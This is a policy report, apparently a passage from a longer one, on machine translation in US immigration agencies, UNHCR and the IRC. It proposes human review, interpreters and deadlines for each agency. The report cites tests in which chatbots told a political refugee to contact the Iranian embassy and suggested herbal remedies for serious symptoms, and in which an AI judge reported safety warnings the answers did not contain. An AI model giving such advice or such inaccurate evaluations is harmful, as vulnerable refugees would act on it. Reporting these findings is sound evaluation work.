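A mistranslated date could put someone in this group. Suppose a Guatemalan applicant arrived on 3 May 2025 and applied on 10 April 2026, within the one-year deadline. His Spanish statement gives his arrival date as 3/5/2025. If software translates that as March 5 and he copies it onto the form, he appears to have applied five weeks late. At an interview, an officer normally goes through the form with the applicant and notes corrections, so the applicant would have a good chance of correcting the date. Without an interview, the officer may see only a late application.

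DHS argues that interviewing someone who can't get asylum from USCIS duplicates a judge's work. Skipping those interviews would free officers and interpreters for stronger claims and shorten waits. A referral doesn't deny the claim, and USCIS can still offer anyone an interview and must hold one before granting or denying asylum. DHS acknowledges that officers may refer some people who could have received asylum from USCIS, but expects this to be rare.

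That defence depends on the judge hearing the person. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project points out that, according to a footnote in the rule, judges may now reject some asylum applications without a hearing. An applicant could then lose at both stages without speaking to anyone who decides the case, and the officer and the judge would know little about the claim beyond the English version of the written account. DHS's estimate that mistakes will be rare also depends on the file being accurate, which an officer can't judge from the English alone.

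The rule also no longer requires referral letters to assess the applicant's credibility. This saves officers time and may prevent some unfair findings based on bad translations. But if an officer notices an apparent contradiction and the letter doesn't mention it, the applicant loses an early warning of a translation error. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, reads the rule as allowing officers to judge credibility from paper applications alone, and argues that DHS has no legal power to permit this.

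Four organisations that represent asylum seekers sued on 19 August 2026 in *Immigration Equality v. Mullin*. They argue that the rule is arbitrary and contrary to law, and that DHS should have consulted the public before issuing it. Five days later, their lawyers asked the court to suspend the rule, according to the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies' *Immigration Equality et al. v. Mullin* (2026), which lists the case as open. *DOJ Says Groups Can't Halt Rule Skipping Asylum Interviews* (Eakin, 2026) reports that the government replied in September that the organisations have no standing to sue. If the organisations win, applicants will get their interviews back but will still have to supply the interpreter.

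### Interpreters at USCIS interviews

8 CFR 208.9(g) requires asylum applicants to bring their own interpreter. The interpreter must be at least 18 and fluent in both languages, and can't be the applicant's lawyer, a witness or an employee of the applicant's government.

These limits exclude some obvious conflicts of interest, but the regulation doesn't require interpreters to pass a test or hold a qualification. An applicant who can't afford a professional may bring a cousin, even if she has to describe a rape. If she used an app to translate her written statement, the officer may also hold it against her when the app's version differs from the cousin's.

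During the pandemic, USCIS supplied telephone interpreters for these interviews under a temporary rule that ended in September 2023. Bringing the service back would cost money and wouldn't cover every language, but it would give most applicants an interpreter with no family tie to them. If USCIS interviews fewer people under the new rule, it should need fewer interpreters.

### Steps for each agency

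The dates below are proposals, and the earliest allow for the annual inventory, which DHS last published in late January.

| By | Who acts | Step | What to publish to show it was done | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | DHS chief AI officer | List everything staff use to translate, including chatbots and phone apps | Each tool's languages, uses, start date and level of human review | Policy |
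| 31 January 2027 | DHS chief AI officer | Stop treating a check by someone who can't understand the source as grounds for avoiding the high-impact label | The new rule, and a written reason for each translation tool without the label | Policy |
| 28 February 2027 | ICE | Use interpreters for any interview that can affect a case, and keep the live tool for emergencies and routine exchanges | Monthly numbers of interviews with an interpreter and with the tool alone | Policy |
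| 28 February 2027 | USCIS | Before a referral without an interview, have a qualified reviewer check the translated passages it depends on, or offer an interview | Numbers of files checked, errors found and interviews offered | Policy |
| 31 March 2027 | ICE | Test the live tool in every language and both directions | Critical errors for each language, and the languages withdrawn | Policy |
| 31 March 2027 | CBP | Confirm each person's language, and use an interpreter for questions about fear of return | The share of a random sample in which CBP recorded the right language | Policy |
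| 30 June 2027 | ICE | Trace the interviews that relied on the live tool since June 2025, and tell the people concerned | Numbers of interviews traced, people told and records corrected | Policy |
| 30 June 2027 | CBP | Require bilingual revision before an officer uses a translated social media post against someone | Number of posts revised, and how often the meaning changed | Policy |
| 30 September 2027 | USCIS | Ask on Form I-589 how the applicant translated the account, and invite them to attach the original | The revised form, in use | A new form, after public comment |
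| 31 December 2027 | USCIS | Provide interpreters at asylum interviews | The languages offered, and interviews postponed because no interpreter was available | A new regulation, and money |

ICE should start human review with interviews, because an officer can act on a mistranslated answer within minutes. ICE reported spending $4.5 million on professional interpreting, translation and transcription in fiscal 2024. Its 2026 budget adds $1.4 million for AI in a mobile translation app, according to GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*. The app could be very useful for telling someone when a bus leaves, but ICE shouldn't count the app's speed as a saving in interviews until it has included the cost of human review.

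The forms that detainees must sign need similar care. ICE has translated them into eight languages. Paying professionals to translate them into more languages, and to record them for people who don't read, would be a one-time expense for each version of a form. Officers would then have no reason to use an app to translate the same form each time someone has to sign it.

USCIS can check files before referral without having every page translated again. If an officer wants to refer someone for applying late, the reviewer needs to compare the translation with the original only in the passages about arrival and any reasons for the delay. At 15 minutes a file and $50 an hour, checking all 132,167 expected referrals would take about 33,000 hours and cost about $1.7 million a year. The cost could be lower because some applicants write in English, or higher because some files are handwritten or in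 rare languages. At the rates used earlier, it would cost about $57 million to have one person translate a 2,000-word statement for every applicant and another revise it.

A referral for a weak claim would need more work, because the whole account matters. The reviewer also can't check an account that someone dictated into an app without keeping the original. In those cases USCIS should offer an interview, which the interim rule already allows. This would give applicants a reason to disclose that they used AI, so the form should explain that disclosing it won't count against them.

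Tracing the past year's interviews will be the most awkward step for ICE, since it may reveal mistakes in cases that have already ended in deportation. If ICE has the audio, a qualified reviewer can start with the interviews that officials later used against someone. If it has no audio, its lawyers should stop relying on the disputed answers. Where a serious error affected a deportation order, ICE's lawyers can join the person in asking the court to reopen the case. Joint requests are exempt from the usual 90-day deadline, so this would not require a new law.

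CBP's results will be hard to judge from its own records, because a file looks normal even when an officer has wrongly entered "Spanish" for a Mam speaker. An interpreter should therefore call a random sample of people within a few days and ask which language they speak best. CBP should publish the results for Indigenous languages separately, because the many correct entries for Spanish speakers would make a combined error rate look low.

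### What needs Congress

DHS can withdraw its own policies as easily as it adopts them, and its chief AI officer can waive them. A regulation lasts longer, because the department normally has to consult the public before changing it, but a later administration can still repeal it. Only Congress can give people in the immigration system a right to human review that DHS can't waive or repeal.

The simplest model is the healthcare rule. Congress could require human review of immigration agencies' AI translations under the same conditions, and require a qualified interpreter for live speech, with an exception for emergencies. Congress would also have to let people enforce these duties in court, since a detainee gains little from a right that only DHS can enforce.

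Congress could also settle the dispute over interviews by amending the asylum statute to guarantee applicants an interview before referral. DHS maintains that the statute gives them no right to one, so even if the current lawsuit succeeds because DHS failed to consult the public, the department could hold a consultation and try again to refer applicants without interviews.

The statute also sets the 90-day deadline for most requests to reopen a deportation case. People who discover a mistranslation after that often depend on ICE's agreement or a judge's discretion. Congress could start the 90 days when the person learned of the error, provided they acted promptly and the error could have changed the decision.

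Congress may also need to approve extra money. USCIS pays for most of its work from fees and could raise those fees to fund interpreters, though charging asylum seekers more would defeat part of the purpose. ICE and CBP depend mainly on money from Congress. They could begin with their existing interpreter contracts, but a permanent supply of reviewers for languages such as Mam would probably need a separate budget.

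## What UNHCR and the International Rescue Committee would need to do

Congress has little power over how the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) uses AI translation, and most courts have none. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an American aid organisation, must obey the law wherever it works, but few of the refugees it helps could afford to sue. Human review in both organisations therefore depends mainly on internal rules and on funding, which aid cuts have made scarce.

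### Where UNHCR uses AI translation

UNHCR (2026) lists translation among its staff's everyday uses of AI. It is also developing tools that handle refugees' own words. UNHCR (2025) describes most of these tools in its AI strategy.

| Tool | What it does | Latest published stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant for UNHCR's Help websites | Directs people to information on rights and services in their own language | Planned (July 2026) |
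| Digital Gateway | Guides people through registration, aid and appointments, by text or voice | In development (July 2026) |
| Feedback tool | Transcribes, translates and analyses anonymised interviews and group discussions | In development (August 2025) |
| Interview transcription | Turns speech into text, starting with Sorani Kurdish in Iraq | In development (August 2025) |
| CareLine | Sorts refugees' emails and finds duplicates | Refugees in Thailand have begun using it |

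UNHCR promises human oversight of all its AI. But it hasn't published these tools' error rates in any language or said whether anyone who knows both languages checks their translations.

According to UNHCR's *CareLine*, staff still make every decision that affects an individual. It is unclear from this account whether the tool translates emails, but even if it only sorts them, it can delay help. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, a model rated the same situation anywhere from "not urgent" to "critical" depending on the language.

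The feedback tool carries a different risk, that a mistranslation hides a report of abuse. Someone in a group discussion may mention that a guard demands sex in exchange for food. If the translation says "the guard asks for favours", analysts may miss it, and if the record is anonymous, they can't easily find the speaker. A bilingual staff member should look for such disclosures before anyone removes the names.

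### Refugee status determination

Where a country hasn't joined the 1951 Refugee Convention or has no working asylum system, UNHCR often decides who is a refugee, a process it calls refugee status determination. In Malaysia, for example, a Somali applicant explains her fear of return in an interview with a UNHCR officer rather than a government official. Recognition may bring aid, some protection from deportation, or a chance of resettlement elsewhere. UNHCR holds about 25,000 of these interviews a year, which last three hours on average. It is developing software to find delays in the process, but says it won't automate decisions on who qualifies.

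UNHCR (2020) wrote its procedural standards for human interpreters. Under them, applicants should have a trained and qualified interpreter at every stage, from registration to appeal, so an office that offered only an app would not meet them. UNHCR also treats telephone and video interpreting as a last resort, and as generally unsuitable for children, detainees and people suffering the effects of torture, so it has even more reason to be cautious about software.

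AI could help more with written evidence. Under the standards, staff should have documents translated before the interview if possible, and having a bilingual reviser correct an AI draft could make that easier. UNHCR can adapt its existing rules for interpreters.

| Rule for interpreters | Equivalent rule for AI translation |
|---|---|
| Competence: the officer must establish that the interpreter is fluent in the applicant's language and dialect | The office has tested the tool in that dialect and direction, and the reviewer speaks it |
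| Impartiality: interpreters must not assess whether the applicant is credible | The tool only translates, and doesn't summarise, tidy or comment on the account |
| Confidentiality: interpreters sign an undertaking, hand over their notes and have no access to case databases | The office uses a closed tool that keeps no text and can't search other cases |
| Objections: applicants can raise concerns about an interpreter in confidence | Applicants can refuse AI in private, without giving a reason |
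| Read-back: officers read back the most relevant passages and any that were unclear | A human interpreter reads back every passage that software translated |
| Supervision: offices check interpreters' work, for example by listening to recordings | A second reviewer compares a random sample with the original words |

The existing read-back rule has two weaknesses. If an office is short of time, the officer may summarise the account instead of reading it back, and a summary can leave out the mistranslated detail. The officer also adds any correction at the end of the transcript without changing the original answer. This preserves the evidence, but a hurried reader may see only the wrong version. A note beside the original answer would prevent that.

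Officers assessing credibility also have to consider dialect, and should allow for possible misunderstandings if the interpreter's dialect differs from the applicant's. UNHCR should extend this rule to AI translation, so that no officer counts a discrepancy against someone until a qualified reviewer has checked the source. The standards generally require officers to put inconsistencies to the applicant before relying on them. When officers do this, they should have both versions read to her in her own language.

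Recordings also matter in UNHCR interviews. UNHCR strongly encourages its offices to record interviews, but lets them keep a written transcript instead, and applicants may not make their own recordings. DH, the Somali man who used the Home Office's audio to show what he had said, might not have had that proof after a UNHCR interview.

Automated transcription could help with this. UNHCR estimates that it could save up to 25,000 hours a year, or about an hour per interview. If the software transcribed both the applicant's Sorani and the interpreter's English, a reviewer could find and compare a disputed passage much faster. UNHCR acknowledges that poor audio and multilingual conversations make transcription difficult. Offices would still need to keep the audio.

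### Data protection and UN immunity

UNHCR's *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy*, adopted in 2022, gives people rights over their data and a process for complaints and redress. UNHCR's 2015 policy already let people ask for inaccurate data to be corrected. UNHCR should state explicitly that a mistranslated statement is inaccurate personal data, so that offices don't dismiss a correction request as an attempt to reargue the claim.

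UNHCR's AI strategy adds testing with refugees and, when staff plan a new tool, an impact assessment. Its information security chief keeps a register of applications, including those that use AI. These measures are sensible but internal. Publishing the parts of the register and assessments that concern translation would let outsiders check whether UNHCR had tested translation in Tigrinya, for example.

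Someone harmed by a UNHCR mistranslation usually can't sue the agency, because a 1946 convention protects the UN from lawsuits unless it waives its immunity. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, gives Haiti as an example of the UN invoking immunity. Peacekeepers brought cholera there in 2010 and thousands of people died, but American courts dismissed the victims' case. But without immunity, a hostile government could use its own courts to obtain refugees' files or to punish UNHCR for protecting the government's opponents.

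*The Operation of UNHCR's Accountability Mechanisms* (Pallis, 2005) contrasts this with countries where refugees can hold the state to account in court, at least to some extent. It also found that appeal rights in UNHCR's own procedure were often limited. The 2020 standards provide for appeals, but UNHCR decides them.

A translation error can go uncorrected under UNHCR's existing procedures. The complaints procedure accepts objections to interpreting but can't review whether a decision was correct. The Inspector General's Office investigates misconduct, and there may be none if software confuses two ministries. An appeal can correct the decision, but not if the appeal officer relies on the same faulty English translation.

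UNHCR should let applicants ask at any stage for a reviewer who had no part in the case to check a translation against the source. Applicants who still disagree should be able to go to a small panel of people who don't work for UNHCR. The panel would need access to recordings, its own translators, and the power to require a new interview. It could be fairly cheap because it wouldn't decide who is a refugee. An outside translator could check ten disputed minutes of audio in about half an hour.

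### The IRC, Signpost and ALMA

The IRC's main information service is Signpost, which began in 2015 by answering refugees' questions on Facebook and WhatsApp. According to IRC (2026), it has reached more than 20 million people in nearly 30 countries and over 25 languages. Andre Heller, who took over the project in 2020, says its staff have held 500,000 one-to-one online consultations.

In an early *FAQ*, Signpost judged chatbots unable to meet refugees' complex needs. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that by late 2024 the IRC was testing them in 11 languages in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy. The IRC has since piloted AI agents in eight countries. Most of the published detail is about how the agents help staff, but in some places they deal directly with refugees.

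In the early pilots, the systems met the IRC's quality standards about 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%. The IRC concluded that a person had to check answers before they went out. If a team answered 200 questions a day with such a system and no review, about 50 answers would fall below standard. Not all would be dangerous, and newer models are probably better. The productivity gain came from systems that still needed human review, so an organisation can save time while keeping the review.

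The IRC has also used other checks. Local organisations vetted the information behind the chatbots, according to a 2024 report by ABC News. A Signpost document from the same year describes software that compares each answer with 58 rules based on humanitarian principles. These rules might stop an answer that encourages a dangerous journey, but they wouldn't catch a translation error such as "Thursday" for "Tuesday".

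The IRC now says that AI should answer people directly only when it has proved reliable. That is a good principle, but the IRC hasn't published the reliability threshold, the results for each language, or a list of the services where AI answers without a person checking first. It also hasn't said whether the staff who check answers read the refugee's language.

The IRC introduced a separate assistant, ALMA, for refugees and other newcomers to the United States (IRC, 2025). It answers on WhatsApp in English, Spanish, Swahili and "Dari/Farsi", on subjects such as jobs, housing, documents and rights. The IRC says that ALMA isn't a legal adviser and that it refers people to local help, but the announcement describes no human check of ALMA's answers. ALMA also treats Dari and Farsi as one language, which could confuse Afghans.

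These services publish general information and advise individuals, and the two need different checks. Public information, such as an article on how to register for school, goes to thousands of people and needs one bilingual revision before publication. Individual advice is harder because it depends on the person's situation. "Can I work?" may have different answers for a recognised refugee and her cousin whose claim is pending. A moderator who knows the language and local rules should check such answers until tests show that the assistant handles that subject reliably in that language.

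Medical and protection casework needs a human interpreter or translator. If a woman asks Signpost's assistant for a clinic's address and then writes that her employer has taken her passport, it should pass her to a trained caseworker immediately. The IRC also has AI tools for identifying and responding to human trafficking. In these cases, a mistranslated reply could alert the trafficker or send the victim back to him.

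### Trials in refugee languages

*MaTIAS* (De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes a Belgian trial that shows both the value and the limits of AI for public information. Staff in seven asylum reception centres typed short messages about activities or repairs, and commercial translation software sent them to residents' WhatsApp accounts in up to 14 languages. Messages went only from staff to residents, and the researchers told staff never to include personal data.

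In March 2026, one expert per language assessed 40 real messages. The Arabic, Persian and Somali translations were acceptable, though some took effort to understand. The Pashto translations were too formal. The translations into Tigrinya, one of the languages staff used most, often lost the core meaning. Residents' feedback was still very positive, perhaps because centre staff collected it or because residents couldn't tell what was missing.

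Respond Crisis Translation and the research group Taraaz tested the advice chatbots give on questions typical of refugees and asylum seekers. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, eight linguists made 655 evaluations of answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. Every model gave worse answers in these languages than in English, and the gaps in accuracy were largest in Sorani and Pashto.

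One Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. Bilingual revision alone might not catch this, because the Farsi could be perfect. In the languages other than English, an undocumented person who described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss got a list of herbal remedies every time. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to give the list and advised seeing a doctor. A safety test in English therefore doesn't show that an assistant is safe in Pashto.

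The team also used a Gemini-based judge to evaluate the answers. The linguists found differences in tone and empathy in 241 cases, while the judge found them in 159. Tone is partly a matter of opinion, but the judge also reported safety warnings in some answers that had none. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show how often today's best assistants make such mistakes. The IRC and UNHCR could repeat the test on their own tools, since the platform is open source.

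UNHCR prefers open-source software where feasible. An office can run an open model on its own computers, so asylum accounts never reach an outside supplier and the model keeps working when the internet fails. But the crisis study found very poor results for several open models in languages such as Tigrinya and Dari, and all of them translated worse out of English than into it. The study included a very small version of Meta's Llama, so a larger model may do better. UNHCR should compare the open model with a closed commercial service before deciding whether the risk of poor translation outweighs the risks of sending accounts to a supplier and relying on the internet.

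### Help from language organisations

The non-profit CLEAR Global, which runs Translators without Borders, offers unedited machine translation only for purposes such as a quick overview of user feedback. Its *Language and Communication Services* describes machine translation as normally one step in a longer process. Respond Crisis Translation recommends that trained, trauma-informed linguists review AI translations, especially in asylum, detention and healthcare, and that native speakers test each tool before use. Both organisations stand to benefit from this advice, but the Belgian results support it.

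Tarjimly connects refugees and aid workers with volunteer interpreters, often within 30 seconds. It joined CLEAR Global in 2026, and together they have over 200,000 volunteers, according to Localization Today's *The Future of Humanitarian Language Services* (2026). The DRK Foundation, which funds non-profits, reports that users can choose an interpreter by gender or dialect, and that Tarjimly trains and hires refugees for rarer languages and sensitive cases. Tarjimly's "First Pass" tool produces an AI draft for a volunteer to revise.

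Volunteers can't replace paid interpreters, though. An Inquirer.net article, *Tarjimly*, reports that the service provided 1,087,694 minutes of interpreting in 2024, or about 18,000 hours. UNHCR's status interviews alone take about 75,000 hours a year. According to the article, volunteers' translations also feed back into Tarjimly's AI. That may improve tools for neglected languages, but UNHCR and the IRC should stipulate in writing that case material is excluded. UNHCR would also have to train any volunteer who interpreted for status determination and have them sign a confidentiality undertaking.

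### Aid cuts

In 2025, the US government dismantled its aid agency, USAID, and European governments moved aid money to defence. Signpost lost funding, Heller says, and the IRC merged its technology team with another. Meanwhile, demand for AI inside the IRC was growing faster than the team could meet it. Staff at other organisations have also taken up AI quickly. Alternatives Humanitaires' *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,539 people in which 93% had used AI tools but only 22% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. AI users may have been more likely to respond, but the gap suggests that many staff decide for themselves what is safe to translate.

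The same cuts have made reviewers harder to find. CLEAR Global's *From words to impact* (2025), an evaluation of its work in north-east Nigeria, reports that many organisations struggled to find a suitable alternative after a grant-funded translation service stopped. The service had helped them use languages other than Hausa, such as Kanuri, Fulfulde and Shuwa Arabic.

When an office loses its translators, AI may be the only way to reply to everyone. That justifies using it for a notice about a water delivery, but an office short of money should translate fewer texts before it cuts human review of those where a mistranslation could be dangerous.

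### What a small office can afford

Suppose a field office works in Arabic, Dari and Somali and receives 600 messages a month. It pays local reviewers $25 an hour and telephone interpreters $1 a minute. These rates are illustrative, and the table uses the working speeds given earlier.

| Monthly work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revise AI translations of ten 200-word notices in three languages | 8.6 | $214 |
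| Skim every incoming message in the original for signs of danger | 10 | $250 |
| Interpret 20 half-hour casework conversations by telephone | 10 | $600 |
| Translate 3,000 words of case documents from scratch | 10 | $250 |
| Have a second person recheck a sample | 4 | $100 |
| Subscribe to a closed AI translation tool | | $60 |
| Total | 42.6 | $1,474 |

This comes to about $17,700 a year. Testing the tool on 100 messages in each language before use, at five minutes a message, would add a one-time $625. If the office worked in Tigrinya instead of Somali, a person should translate those notices from scratch, which would add only about $95 a month. Case documents cost more if they are long, and a second translator should revise any that will decide an asylum claim.

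An office that can't afford all this should publish fewer notices but keep the screening and the telephone interpreter. Several agencies in one town could also share a Somali reviewer, since each may have too little work for a full-time post.

Donors should fund shared pools of reviewers for several years, so that the service doesn't stop when one grant ends. They should also pay for tests in refugee languages and require grantees to publish the results. Google.org gave Tarjimly $1.3 million for work that included First Pass, according to WHEC's *A volunteer network of interpreters wants to make refugees' languages more accessible*. The same sum would cover this budget in about 73 offices for a year. The grant could still be good value, because First Pass may save many volunteers' time. But AI drafts need reviewers, so donors should budget for both.

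### Actions for UNHCR

The dates in both lists are proposals.

| By | Step | Evidence that UNHCR has done it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | List every tool that translates for refugees or translates their words | A public list with each tool's languages, purpose and level of human review |
| 31 March 2027 | Test CareLine with the same urgent messages in every main language | The share of urgent messages it missed in each language |
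| 30 June 2027 | Add AI to the procedural standards, with human interpreters for status interviews and bilingual revision of AI-translated evidence | The revised standards, and yearly counts of interviews and documents by type of translation |
| 30 June 2027 | Confirm that people can have mistranslations corrected under the data policy | Numbers of requests, corrections and refusals, with typical waiting times |
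| Before each launch | Test the Help assistant and Digital Gateway in each language, with refugees and qualified reviewers | Critical errors found, and languages held back |
| 31 December 2027 | Record registration and status interviews wherever the office can store the audio safely | The share recorded in each country, and the reasons for gaps |
| 31 December 2027 | Set up an independent panel for translation disputes | An annual report on complaints, errors confirmed and decisions reopened |

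### Actions for the IRC

| By | Step | Evidence that the IRC has done it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | Disclose where Signpost's agents and ALMA answer people without a prior human check | A public list by country, language and subject |
| 31 March 2027 | Ensure that anyone who checks an answer reads the language the refugee will receive | The share of checked answers that met this rule |
| 31 March 2027 | Send medical, violence, trafficking and legal-status cases to trained staff | The share of planted test messages that reached the right person, and how long they took |
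| 30 June 2027 | Test each assistant in each language, with Dari separate from Farsi | Critical errors in both the advice and the translation |
| 30 June 2027 | Trace and correct wrong answers after sending them | Numbers of errors found, people affected and people reached |
| From the next AI grant | Include reviewers in every technology budget | Spending on reviewers beside spending on software, for each language |
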